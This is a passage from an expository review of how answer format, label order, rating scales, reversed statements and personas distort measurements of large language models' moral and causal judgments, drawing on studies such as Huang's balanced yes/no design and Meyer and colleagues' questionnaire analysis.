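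A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the scenarios are not balanced. In the data Oh and Demberg regenerated with Takemoto's method, the option that spared the old was "Case 1" in about three quarters of the pairs that set old against young. The same was true of the options that spared men and those that spared the larger group. A program that always answered "Case 1" would appear to value the old above the young, men above women and many lives above few. In the pairs that set passengers against pedestrians, the passengers were always on the same side.

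Something like this happened with Llama 2 7B. Under the original labels, 53% of its valid answers were "Case 1". Under the new ones, its valid answers were almost always "(B)", and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Oh and Demberg then generated new scenarios with each attribute equally often in either position, which is a form of counterbalancing. Two versions of OLMo, another open model, answered "Case 2" at least 95% of the time, so they now showed almost no preference on many attributes. Larger models such as GPT-4 still had preferences, but many of these preferences differed substantially from those in the original study.

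Balancing the options keeps a model's preference for one answer from being mistaken for a value, but it doesn't show whether the model is favouring a label, a position or something else. Oh and Demberg found that swapping only the labels changed 10% of Mistral 7B's choices, while swapping the two descriptions changed 78%. Both swaps give each description the other label, but only the second also moves it to the other position. If the percentages count changes in which group the model spared, as they appear to, Mistral was mostly choosing by position, not by label as Oh and Demberg infer.

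The large Llama model's choices were more stable when the moral difference between the options was clearer. Across seven kinds of prompt change, an average of 16% of its choices were unstable when it chose between humans and pets, compared with 70% when it chose between men and women. A model may reasonably have no preference between sparing men and sparing women, in which case nothing counteracts the effect of an option's label or position.

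### Separating the word from the position

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) tries to separate the sources of the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. The first version appeared in July 2026, and a much larger revision followed later that year. It draws on 1.35 million separate calls to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. The 20 dilemmas, 19 of them worded exactly as in Cheung and colleagues' study, include a tyrannicide and an assisted suicide. In each dilemma, one option has better consequences and the other follows a moral rule. The main analysis uses 18 of them because several models refused to answer the two about a vet.

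The design starts by flipping one word. Half the prompts ask "Do you approve" of the act, and the other half ask "Do you oppose" it. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the act when favouring it takes a "yes", and p₋ the share that favour it when that takes a "no". Huang then calculates

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The first number, z, measures the model's stance on the act, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always for). The second, b, measures the effect of the answer format, from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes").

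Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" in 20% of runs and "no" to "Do you oppose?" in 90%. Then p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.9, so z is 0.1 and b is −0.7. Someone who asked only the first question would report that the model is 80% against the act, while someone who asked only the second would report that it is 90% in favour.

In these prompts "no" is still always the last option, so a preference for the word can't be distinguished from a preference for the last position. Repeating the pair of questions with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no" separates the two. A preference for one of the words has the same effect on b in both orders, while a preference for the last position lowers b when "no" is last and raises it when "yes" is last. The average of the two values of b therefore measures the preference for a word, and half the difference between them measures the preference for a position.

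For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, b is −0.91 in the usual order, meaning the model answered "no" about 95% of the time. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to its position. So b must have been about −0.48 with "no" printed first, because the average of −0.91 and −0.48 is about −0.70 and half the difference is about −0.21. The model still leaned heavily toward "no" when "yes" was the last option.

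A pull this strong forces the measured stance, z, close to 0. Because p₊ and p₋ lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values of z and b can't add up to more than 1, so with b at −0.91 the average z must lie between −0.09 and 0.09. A model that answers "no" to everything gets a z of exactly 0, the same as an undecided model, even though its answers give no information about the dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues found a related problem when they averaged over presentation orders and levels of severity: for three of their five models, the resulting ranking of moral principles matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Balanced prompts remove a bias from the average, but the average may still not match any answer the model would give.

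The figure for Sonnet 4.5 is also based on some of the least complete data in the study. Huang could use only 43% of the planned sets of matching prompts, because the rest contained at least one unreadable answer. Even so, the pull is clearly large, with an uncertainty range of −0.98 to −0.80. A pull this large was not typical of the ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a b of −0.74 and Claude Opus 5 had a b of −0.32, but GPT-5.5 was close to zero, and the newer Sonnet 5 leaned very slightly toward "yes".

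Answering "no" to both questions isn't necessarily a contradiction, since someone with no opinion neither approves nor opposes. Huang gives several reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the result. GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 4.5 were both close to undecided on almost all the dilemmas, but GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no pull toward "no". The strongest evidence comes from a second set of prompts, which replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, one for each course of action. A neutral respondent can't consistently answer "no" to both of those. Yet b moved further toward "no", from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5.

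### When the letter "A" means yes

The −0.70 could come from the word "no" or from the verdict it expresses, since a model might tend to reject whatever it is asked about. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with arbitrary labels. One prompt asks for "A" for yes or "B" for no, and another reverses the meanings. Two verbs, two label meanings and two orders make eight prompts per dilemma. Averaged over all eight, a consistent respondent gives the affirmative verdict exactly half the time.

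When answering with letters, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no bias toward either verdict (+0.04) but a bias of about 0.40 toward one of the letters. This suggests that its earlier answers followed the printed word, although only 11 of the 18 dilemmas gave usable data for this test. In the July version, Huang reported almost no bias toward either verdict in any leading model tested.

The revision added newer models, and the conclusion no longer held. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when it answered "yes" or "no", with a b of −0.08. With letters, its pull toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42, so it affirmed about 71% of the time. It often said in effect that it both approved of an act and opposed it. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and the usual yes/no questions had not revealed it, even in both orders. The pull was almost as strong with digits (+0.38) and plus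 and minus signs (+0.39), so it doesn't depend on the letters.

When Luna answers in ordinary words, a pull toward the word "no" may cancel its pull toward the affirmative verdict. If the two simply add up, the word would have to contribute about −0.45. But when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna had a pull of 0.29 toward the affirmative phrase, which fits poorly with a pull away from affirmative words. The pull toward the affirmative verdict may instead arise mainly when the model has to translate its verdict into a code, but these results don't show which explanation is right.

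The +0.42 also depends on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang recast the whole question instead, Luna's affirmative pull fell to +0.13 with letters and with signs and to +0.07 with digits, none of which could be distinguished from zero, and its ordinary yes/no answers showed a pull toward "no" of 0.29. The direction of the bias therefore varied with the phrasing as well as the model. Researchers can't measure a model's lean toward "no" under one phrasing and subtract it from the model's answers to another.

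### Close calls

The format has its largest effect on dilemmas about which the model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, measured separately with ratings from −1 to 1, then

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s).

Here m is how far the format shifts the model's effective stance, and s sets how sharply its answers change as that stance changes. A model with a small s goes from almost always answering "against" to almost always answering "for" within a narrow range of stances.

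With invented values of −0.2 for m and 0.2 for s, an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) gives p₊ = σ(−1) = 0.27 and p₋ = σ(1) = 0.73, so b = −0.46. A dilemma where the model clearly favours the act (θ = 0.8) gives p₊ = σ(3) = 0.95 and p₋ = σ(5) = 0.99, so b is only −0.04. The shift is the same size in both dilemmas, but in the second it is too small to change the verdict.

A low average bias can therefore mean that the test contained few close calls. Gemini 3 Flash was near its tipping point on only three of the 18 dilemmas. Its b was close to zero, but the fitted curves suggest substantial pulls toward the word "no" and toward the first option, which would partly cancel each other even on close calls. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near its tipping point on 17 dilemmas but showed no clear pull from the word or the position. This is much better evidence of robustness, but with letter labels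 the model still had a pull of +0.22 toward the affirmative verdict.

Huang tested the curves by using those fitted to Haiku 4.5 to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before looking at any yes/no answers. The predicted average pull was −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for the position, against observed values of −0.49 and −0.32. The predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and assuming that the average position effect would stay the same worked better than using the curve. The curve is therefore a reasonable explanation of why the bias is concentrated in close calls, but it is too inaccurate to correct individual answers.

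Boerstler and his co-workers found that people's choices between kidney patients were also least consistent when the decision was close. But those people changed their answers when the same question was repeated, whereas the models' answers here shifted in a particular direction when the format changed.

### What reasoning changes

The table shows the pulls for six models without reasoning and with the most reasoning Huang tested for each. Negative values mean a pull toward the word "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

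| | Word | Position | Verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.14 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.10 | 0.00 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
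| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.07 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

Reasoning shrank the largest pulls but did not remove them all. In Sonnet 4.6, it almost eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the word intact. In Luna, it halved the affirmative pull, but b barely changed, so the ordinary yes/no test would not have shown this improvement. GPT-5.4 mini got slightly worse on the ordinary test, with b rising from +0.01 to +0.19 with a little reasoning and to +0.11 with a lot.

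Models may do little or no reasoning even when asked to. At a low effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and when allowed up to 8,000 tokens, it typically used only seven tokens. A study of "reasoning" versus "no reasoning" under those settings would have compared two nearly identical conditions.

Some of the change in Sonnet 4.6 may also be due to time, since Huang tested its highest reasoning setting about two weeks after the others. In a separate comparison of the same model without reasoning, one measure of order effects went from −0.18 in June to −0.09 in August, while a measure based on flipping the verb stayed at −0.27. The model's identifier had not changed. Prompts can also include text the researcher did not type. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line program by default surrounds a question with a system message of more than 17,000 characters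 about software engineering.

### Ratings and free answers

In Huang's other approach, the models gave separate ratings of how acceptable each act and its alternative were, instead of answering yes or no. The prompts varied the scale's numerical range, which end meant "acceptable", and whether the question was about what is acceptable, what is right or what one should do. The stance θ comes from the difference between the two ratings, averaged over 24 prompt variants.

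Across equivalent variants, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, while each model's highest-rated and lowest-rated dilemmas were at least 1.35 apart. The ratings were steady enough to separate most clear cases, but not close ones. For the median configuration, randomness across repeats of the same prompt accounted for only about 10% of the variation between prompt variants. Repeating a single prompt many times would have missed the other 90% and made the result look far more certain than it was.

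In the free-text version, the model had to decide what it would do and say so in its own words, without answering yes or no or giving a letter. A Claude model and a GPT model then sorted each answer by the course of action it chose. Both found a definite choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and in all of these they agreed on what it was. Changing the order or names of the categories did not reverse any of these decisions.

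That is far better agreement than van Nuenen and Sachdeva got when they sorted free-form replies about Reddit disputes, but the task was much easier because Huang's models were told to choose between two courses of action. The models replying to the Reddit posts were given no options and weren't told to choose. Free-form answers about who is to blame would probably be more like the Reddit replies.

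Within each configuration, the stances from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from the ratings. Their correlation with z, the stance from the balanced yes/no questions, was also 0.87. Three quite different methods therefore ranked the dilemmas similarly, which is good evidence that the models have fairly stable tendencies despite the format effects. The methods could still give opposite verdicts on close dilemmas.

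A model's stance can be stable and still differ from people's. Gemini 3 Flash strongly accepted a sacrifice in a dilemma set in Rwanda, with a θ of +0.99, while the other leading models averaged about −0.67 and people leaned slightly against it. In its free answers, Gemini also accepted the sacrifice and justified it by its consequences. Its disagreement with people is therefore a real difference in judgment, at least for these prompts, whereas a low score for Sonnet 4.5 on a yes/no version could have come mostly from a tendency to answer "no".

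### From choices to causes

These dilemmas are few and well known, and Huang kept the stories fixed. The dilemmas also concern what to do, so we can't assume biases of the same size for questions like "Did Billy cause the horse to break?" Some bias still seems likely, since much of the bias in the Claude models followed the printed answer rather than the verdict, and Braun's legal questions were also sensitive to the format. Causation benchmarks such as MoCa, which has many stories that people disagree about, may be especially prone to such bias if those stories are also close calls for models.

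A pull toward "no" could also make the norm effect, people's tendency to single out whoever broke a rule, look smaller in a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's stance on "Billy caused it" is 0.2 when he broke a rule and −0.2 when he didn't, and that s is 0.2. Without any pull, the model answers "yes" 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, a norm effect of 46 points. A pull toward "no" of 0.4 lowers these figures to 27% and 5%. The norm effect shrinks to 22 points, although the difference between the model's two stances hasn't changed. A researcher who compared the model with people might conclude that rule-breaking affects its judgments less than theirs.

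Huang's full design is harder to apply to causation because "cause" has no ready opposite. "Do you oppose it?" is a natural question, but "Did Billy fail to cause the horse to break?" suggests that he was trying to. Researchers can still reverse the order of the answers and swap what the letters mean, which shows whether a model favors a position or a label. But without an opposite question, they can't tell whether it gives an affirmative answer because it believes Billy was a cause or because it tends to affirm. For blame, they could ask whether Billy is to blame and whether he is blameless, but someone who thinks he is partly to blame might reasonably say "no" to both.

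## Rating scales and answer categories

Someone who thinks Billy is partly to blame has no good answer to a yes/no question, but on a scale from 1 to 7 they can choose 3 or 4. A scale can also show changes that a yes/no question misses. If a model's blame rating falls from 7 to 5 when Billy hasn't heard the rule, then whether he had heard it affected the rating, even if the model would have answered "yes" both times.

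An experimenter who uses a rating scale has to choose the number of steps, the numbers on them, the words at the ends, which end is high, and whether there is a midpoint. These choices can change the question. A respondent who thinks that Billy and Suzy broke the horse together might avoid the top of a scale that ends in "totally", but not the top of one that ends in "a lot". Someone who is certain that Billy was a minor cause should give a low rating when asked how much he caused the damage, but could give a high one when asked how strongly they agree that he caused it.

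### One rating, several verdicts

Turning a rating into a yes or no requires a cut-off. If a respondent rates Billy's causal role at 40 out of 100, a researcher would record "yes" if any real contribution counts as causing, "no" if causing means contributing at least half, and "ambiguous" if everything from 40 to 60 is set aside. When the question itself is yes/no, respondents apply their own cut-off, which the researcher never sees.

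Here are invented causation ratings from one person and one model for four versions of the story.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Billy may ride too | 60 | 10 |
| Billy may not ride but has not heard the rule | 70 | 20 |
| Billy knows the rule | 80 | 30 |
| Billy knows the rule and has already been sent away once | 90 | 40 |

The model's ratings are always 50 points below the person's, so the two sets correlate perfectly. With a cut-off of 50, the person answers "yes" for all four stories and the model answers "no" for all four, so they never match. With a cut-off of 25 they match on two stories, and with a cut-off of 5 they match on all four. A poor match on yes/no questions could therefore come from different ratings, different cut-offs or both.

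Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater is consistently higher than another. In simplified form, it is

V(stories) / (V(stories) + V(raters) + V(rest)).

V is the variance, a measure of spread. The three terms are, in order, the variance between stories, the variance between the raters' averages, and the remaining variance. In the example, the variance is about 167 between stories and 1,250 between the raters' averages of 75 and 25, with none remaining. The intraclass correlation is therefore 167/1,417, or 0.12, although the ordinary correlation is 1. The ChatGPT ratings that Matthew Grizzard and his co-workers collected are a milder, real example.

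The intraclass correlation also depends on how varied the stories are. Li and colleagues compared the average ratings of six models with those of 12 graduate students. On 25 items from a moral benchmark called MoralChoice, the two averages typically differed by 9.5% of the scale, and the intraclass correlation was 0.89. On 25 text summaries, they differed by a similar 10.0%, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.58. The intraclass correlation can be low just because the items differ little from one another, so a reader also needs the mean error.

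### Adding "ambiguous" to causal questions

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 successor to BIG-Bench Hard, added a third answer, "Ambiguous", to its causal judgement questions. Its counts of "yes", "no" and ambiguous questions nearly match MoCa's, so the stories presumably come from MoCa. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025.

| Human answer | Questions | Missed | Right |
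|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 10 | 38 |
| No | 49 | 24 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 44 | 1 |
| All | 142 | 78 | 64 |

Gemini scored 64 out of 142, or 45%. Always answering "no" would have scored 35%. Without the ambiguous questions, Gemini scored 63 out of 97, or 65%, and always answering "no" would have scored 51%.

On the clear questions, Gemini missed about half where people said "no" and a fifth where they said "yes". Either a literal reading of "cause" or a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce this pattern. Cheung and colleagues found the opposite bias, toward "no", in moral dilemmas, so it would be a mistake to correct causation answers for a bias measured on dilemmas.

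Gemini's 65% does not show how it would have scored on a yes/no test, because it could still answer "Ambiguous" on the 97 clear questions, and some of its 34 misses may have been "Ambiguous". Suppose 12 of them were, and that Gemini would have got half of those right without that option. Its score would then be 69 out of 97, or 71%. Removing the option could also change other answers, because offering it suggests that some stories have no clear answer. If a researcher removes the option but keeps all 142 questions, the 45 divided stories need a "yes" or "no" label based on a bare majority.

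The label "ambiguous" also describes MoCa's participants as a group. Participants could split over a story even if none of them found it hard. To get such a question right, a model has to predict that people will disagree.

Newer scores cover the benchmark's whole causal task, which includes other kinds of causal question. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 52.0% on the whole task. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports scores for two moderately sized open models, 50.3% for Qwen3-32B and 54.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B. Stronger models probably score higher. The much smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 46.0% to 55.2% after extra training on causal problems with calculable answers, such as how much forcing one event to happen changes the probability of another. That training did not teach the model how people pick out causes. The scores are not broken down by answer, so the gain could have come entirely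 from the other causal questions.

### The middle of the scale

A midpoint on a graded scale has a similar problem. If a model rates Billy's blame at 4 out of 7, it may be treating him as half to blame, or it may have picked the safest number. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) draws on research with human respondents to argue that a middle category such as "maybe" makes answers ambiguous instead of neutral. Offering a middle category also differs from letting respondents decline to answer. A scale with an even number of steps, like the four-step one in SAB-Bench, has no middle, so undecided respondents have to lean one way.

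In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to changes in the answer options of opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They removed the middle option from one set of 126 questions, and added "don't know" to another set that already had a middle option. Nine models, including several Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models, answered each version 50 times. When a survey removes the middle option, people's answers tend to move to the mild options on either side. When it adds "don't know", some people who would have chosen the middle option choose "don't know" instead.

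No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of change in the study. Typos, which hardly affect people's answers, shifted every model's answers. When the middle option was removed, most of the models tuned on human feedback moved further toward the mild options than the untuned models did. But this is weak evidence that they resemble people, because answers that used to go to the middle had to move to another option. All nine models are long out of date.

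### New numbers for the same judgment

The most direct tests of scale design used ratings of things other than blame or causation. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, which varied in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), in whether they ran from a negative number to a positive one or had no negative numbers, and in whether they allowed fractions.

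To compare scores, they converted each to a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest number on the scale and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75, as does a 15 on a scale from 0 to 20. They then split the 0 to 1 range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted how many texts moved to a different third when they changed one feature of the scale.

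| What changed | Average shift in position | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions or whole numbers only | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| With or without negative numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding alone would produce some of this shift. If a model's judgments were spread evenly along a 3-point scale and it simply rounded them when it couldn't use fractions, the average shift would be 0.125, and 17% of texts would change category without any change of judgment. Jo and colleagues found an average shift of 0.146 on 3-point scales, not much more than rounding would produce. On a 21-point scale, rounding should shift scores by only about 0.013 and move fewer than 2% of texts to another category, but the actual shift was 0.078, and at least 18% of texts changed category at every scale length. Rounding can't explain changes that large on a 21-point scale,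 though random variation between runs may account for part of them, since the measure doesn't subtract a noise floor.

Toxicity ratings were by far the most sensitive to the choice of scale, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. Political leaning and sentiment have two opposite poles, while toxicity runs from none to a lot. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic". A slightly toxic comment might then get +1 on a scale from −2 to +2, which converts to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls in the high third. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same comment might get a 2, which converts to 0.25 and falls in the low third.

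Blame also runs from none to a lot, so a scale from −3 to +3 would probably cause the same trouble for Billy. Causation is less clear because the opposite of causing an outcome is preventing it, and leaving prevention off the scale raised people's ratings in the illusory causation experiments. Negative numbers could therefore be useful on a causation scale but a mistake on a blame scale, which would make a model's blame and causation ratings harder to compare.

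Negative numbers on a scale also affect people's answers. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the end labels were the same. Respondents apparently took negative numbers to mean the opposite of the quality rather than just its absence.

Giving the models detailed criteria for each quality barely changed how much their ratings depended on the scale. If an unclear definition of toxicity had caused this sensitivity, the criteria should have reduced it. The difficulty seems to be in converting a judgment into a number, so a longer definition of blame probably wouldn't help either. More reasoning made the three open models slightly less sensitive to the scale.

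Li and colleagues compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales to find the one on which models agree best with people. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the experiment tested the size of the numbers, not the number of available steps.

| Intraclass correlation, models and people | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| 25 moral items | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
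| GPT-4o alone, all items | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B alone, all items | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

They recommend 0–5, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and 25 moral items rated by 12 graduate students are too little data to rank the scales reliably. Mistral's ratings agreed best with people's on 0–100. On the moral items, each model's ratings were also very consistent across the three scales (an average intraclass correlation of 0.96), so the scale matters less there than the study's title suggests. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that a 0–20 scale worked best when models rated their own confidence in an answer. Probably no single scale is best for every judgment and model. None of these experiments compared a five-point scale with the seven-point scale common in psychology.

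### Two kinds of anchoring

The models in *Rescaling confidence* tended to give ratings at the ends of the scale. The paper calls this anchoring and attributes it to how often particular numbers occur in text. If that is right, a model might rate Billy at 100 out of 100 or 20 out of 20 partly because those numbers are common, and a scale ending at 87 would give a different spread of answers.

Anchoring more often means that a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate toward it. For example, a prompt might include the sentence "Another reader gave Billy 80." The scale stays the same, so its end points can't explain a change in the rating. To measure the effect, a researcher could put 80 in half the prompts and 20 in the other half, then divide the difference between the average ratings by the difference between those two numbers. If the averages were 57 and 45, the result would be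 12/60 = 0.2, meaning that the average ratings differed by a fifth as much as the numbers in the prompts.

The scale experiments described here did not plant numbers in the prompt, so they measure only the first kind. The second could still affect ordinary studies of blame. When a model rates several stories in one conversation, its earlier ratings are in the prompt, and an instruction that gives "for example, 5" as the answer format plants a number by accident. Some movement toward another reader's rating may be reasonable because that rating is evidence about what people think, while a number that only illustrates the answer format is not.

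### Which end means "a lot"

An experimenter can reverse a scale in two ways. One is to print the options from "5: strongly agree" down to "1: strongly disagree", which changes their order but not what each number means. The other is to redefine the numbers so that 1 means "strongly agree". The first change will affect a model that tends to pick the first option listed, and the second will affect a model that tends to pick high numbers.

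In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and measured how many answers stayed the same when the prompt changed. Answers were acceptably stable when the researchers slightly reworded the statements or changed the punctuation before the answer. They were much less stable when the options appeared in reverse order, especially in the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Jung and colleagues cite research showing that reversing the order makes little or no difference to people, but Tjuatja and colleagues cite people's known preference for options at the top of written lists. A study of blame ratings would therefore do better to test people with both orders than to assume that order doesn't affect them.

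*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which asks how far people agree with nine general statements, such as that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall. The original scale runs from 1 to 7 but puts words only on 1, 4 and 7. Models' answers differed significantly between versions of the instructions, so the researchers wrote six versions that list all seven options and averaged the answers. Some versions used numbers and others used words, and some reversed the usual order.

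As with Huang's balanced yes/no questions, averaging can make a constant answer look like a neutral opinion. A model that always answers 7 gets an average of 4. Marraffini and colleagues therefore discarded averages with a very large spread. Falcon 40B's answers to one group of statements had a standard deviation of 2.76. The maximum is 3, which occurs when a model answers 1 half the time and 7 the other half. But the researchers calculated the spread over several statements together, so a model that consistently agreed strongly with some statements and disagreed strongly with others could have just as large a spread. Calculating the spread separately for each statement would distinguish such a model from one that always gives the same number.

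In the averaged ratings, most of the 15 models objected more strongly than the public to harming some people to help others. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 on the statements about such harm, compared with 3.31 for people. These are opinions about general principles, and a model that rejects sacrificing innocent people could still be lenient or harsh towards someone like Billy.

### Statements that pull the answers apart

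Personality researchers more often reverse the statement than the scale. They mix items such as "I worry about things" with items such as "I keep my cool", so an anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. An acquiescent person will agree with both. Researchers can separate the trait from the response bias because the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves both toward agreement.

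Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this with a simple model. Let m be the middle of the scale, F the average answer to the forward statements and R the average answer to the reversed ones. Then

trait = m + (F − R)/2 and bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model rates "Billy is to blame" at 6 out of 7 and "Billy is blameless" at 5. The middle of the scale is 4, so the blame estimate is 4 + (6 − 5)/2 = 4.5 and the bias is (6 + 5)/2 − 4 = 1.5. A researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model blames Billy heavily, but the estimate from both answers is only half a point above the middle. Huang's comparison of "approve" with "oppose" applies the same idea to yes/no answers.

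Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the forward items on anxiety and related feelings tended to agree less with the reversed ones (a correlation of −0.82), while models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other (+0.68). Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

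When a questionnaire has mostly forward items, a model's response bias counts as part of its measured trait, and its answers look reliable because the bias shifts them all in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues could change a model's apparent profile just by choosing different items. Their results are good reason to distrust model comparisons based on one-sided questionnaires.

The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models, so it will be high if the models have similar traits, even if their biases are modest. It does not mean that bias determines most of any single model's answers. The panel also included many small open models. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on two of the five traits, though roughly double on two others.

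This seems easier to apply to blame with a rating scale than with yes/no answers. Someone who thinks Billy is partly to blame can rate both statements 4 out of 7, and the formulas correctly return a blame estimate of 4 and a bias of 0.

Finding the opposite of a causal statement is still a problem when respondents answer on a scale. An experimenter might pair "Billy caused the horse to break" with "The horse breaking had nothing to do with Billy". But a respondent who thinks Billy contributed without being *the* cause would reject both. Ratings of 2 and 1 would give a bias of −2.5, even though the respondent answered sincerely and has no habit of choosing low numbers.

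## Experiments that assign the model a persona

A persona instruction tells the model whose answer to give and leaves the story, the question and the answer options unchanged. Researchers use "persona" for at least four kinds of instruction, any of which could come before a question such as "How much is Billy to blame for the horse breaking?"

| Instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Demographic profile | "You are a 60-year-old woman from Brazil who left school at 14." |
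| Ideology or ethical theory | "You are a utilitarian and judge acts only by their results." |
| Expert role | "You are a judge who hears claims for damaged property." |
| Viewpoint of a party | "You are Suzy. You were on the horse when Billy climbed up." |

The demographic profile contains no view about blame, so the model has to infer one from the woman's age, country and schooling. The utilitarian instruction supplies a standard but doesn't settle how much blame a utilitarian would give a child. The "judge" persona may change the question from who deserves moral criticism to who must pay for the damage, which is what courts decide. Suzy has a stake in the answer, because people may blame her if Billy isn't to blame.

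### Blame in 131 everyday disputes

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of how personas affect blame itself. It used 131 relationship disputes from a collection of Reddit posts. Voters had split evenly on each dispute between blaming the post's author and blaming the other people involved. GPT-4o rewrote the posts as first-person stories of about 200 words. The models then rated each dispute from 1 (strongly blame the author) to 5 (strongly blame the others).

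The researchers drew 500 random combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and put each in the system message as a persona. In the question, they asked the model to judge as an impartial outside observer, but also to reflect every aspect of its assigned identity. In two further tests, they reversed the two options or asked the model to imagine being one of the people in the dispute. These are the average ratings for two of the four models.

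| | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| Personas, as an observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Personas, as an observer, options reversed | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| Personas, as the author of the post | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Personas, as the author's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Without a persona, GPT-4o leaned slightly towards blaming the author. Personas pushed it further in that direction but moved Llama towards blaming the others. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3, which averaged 3.15 without a persona, also moved towards blaming the others. They don't explain why these two models differ from GPT-4o. A pull towards the middle of the scale could explain Llama's shift but not GPT-4o's, which was away from the middle. It also couldn't explain Qwen3's shift if its ratings rose from 3.15, as reported. Qwen3's direction is uncertain, though, because the caption to its results puts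 every persona group below 3, which would be a fall. The caption may be a copying error, since it has the same wording as those for the other models.

The shifts from adding personas are too small to need a special explanation. Reversing the answer options moved GPT-4o's average by 0.13, about as much as adding personas did, and moved Llama's by 0.34, more than three times as much as personas did.

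Blame varied most with the persona's political ideology and personality. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Older personas were slightly harsher on the author than younger ones, and social class made no reliable difference. All of GPT-4o's group averages stayed below 3, so the groups mostly blamed the same party, though they differed in how strongly they blamed the author.

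The personality results are hard to separate from the political ones because the description of a very open person includes "your views are liberal", and the opposite persona is described as tending to be conservative. The disagreeable persona is "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness, competition, arrogance, and apathy". If a model judges differently when given this persona, the cause could be the explicit moral description rather than anything the model associates with personality.

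Having the models speak as someone in the conflict had a much larger effect. Both models shifted blame to the others when speaking as the author and to the author when speaking as the opponent. The gap between the two sides was about 1.5 points on a scale four points wide, at least ten times the effect of adding personas to an observer. Liu and colleagues have no human ratings for this condition, so people who imagine themselves in a quarrel might shift blame just as far.

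Averaging the two sides' ratings would not reliably give the observer's view. Llama's ratings of 3.83 and 2.28 average 3.06, which suggests no preference, but the same model leaned towards blaming the author when it was an observer.

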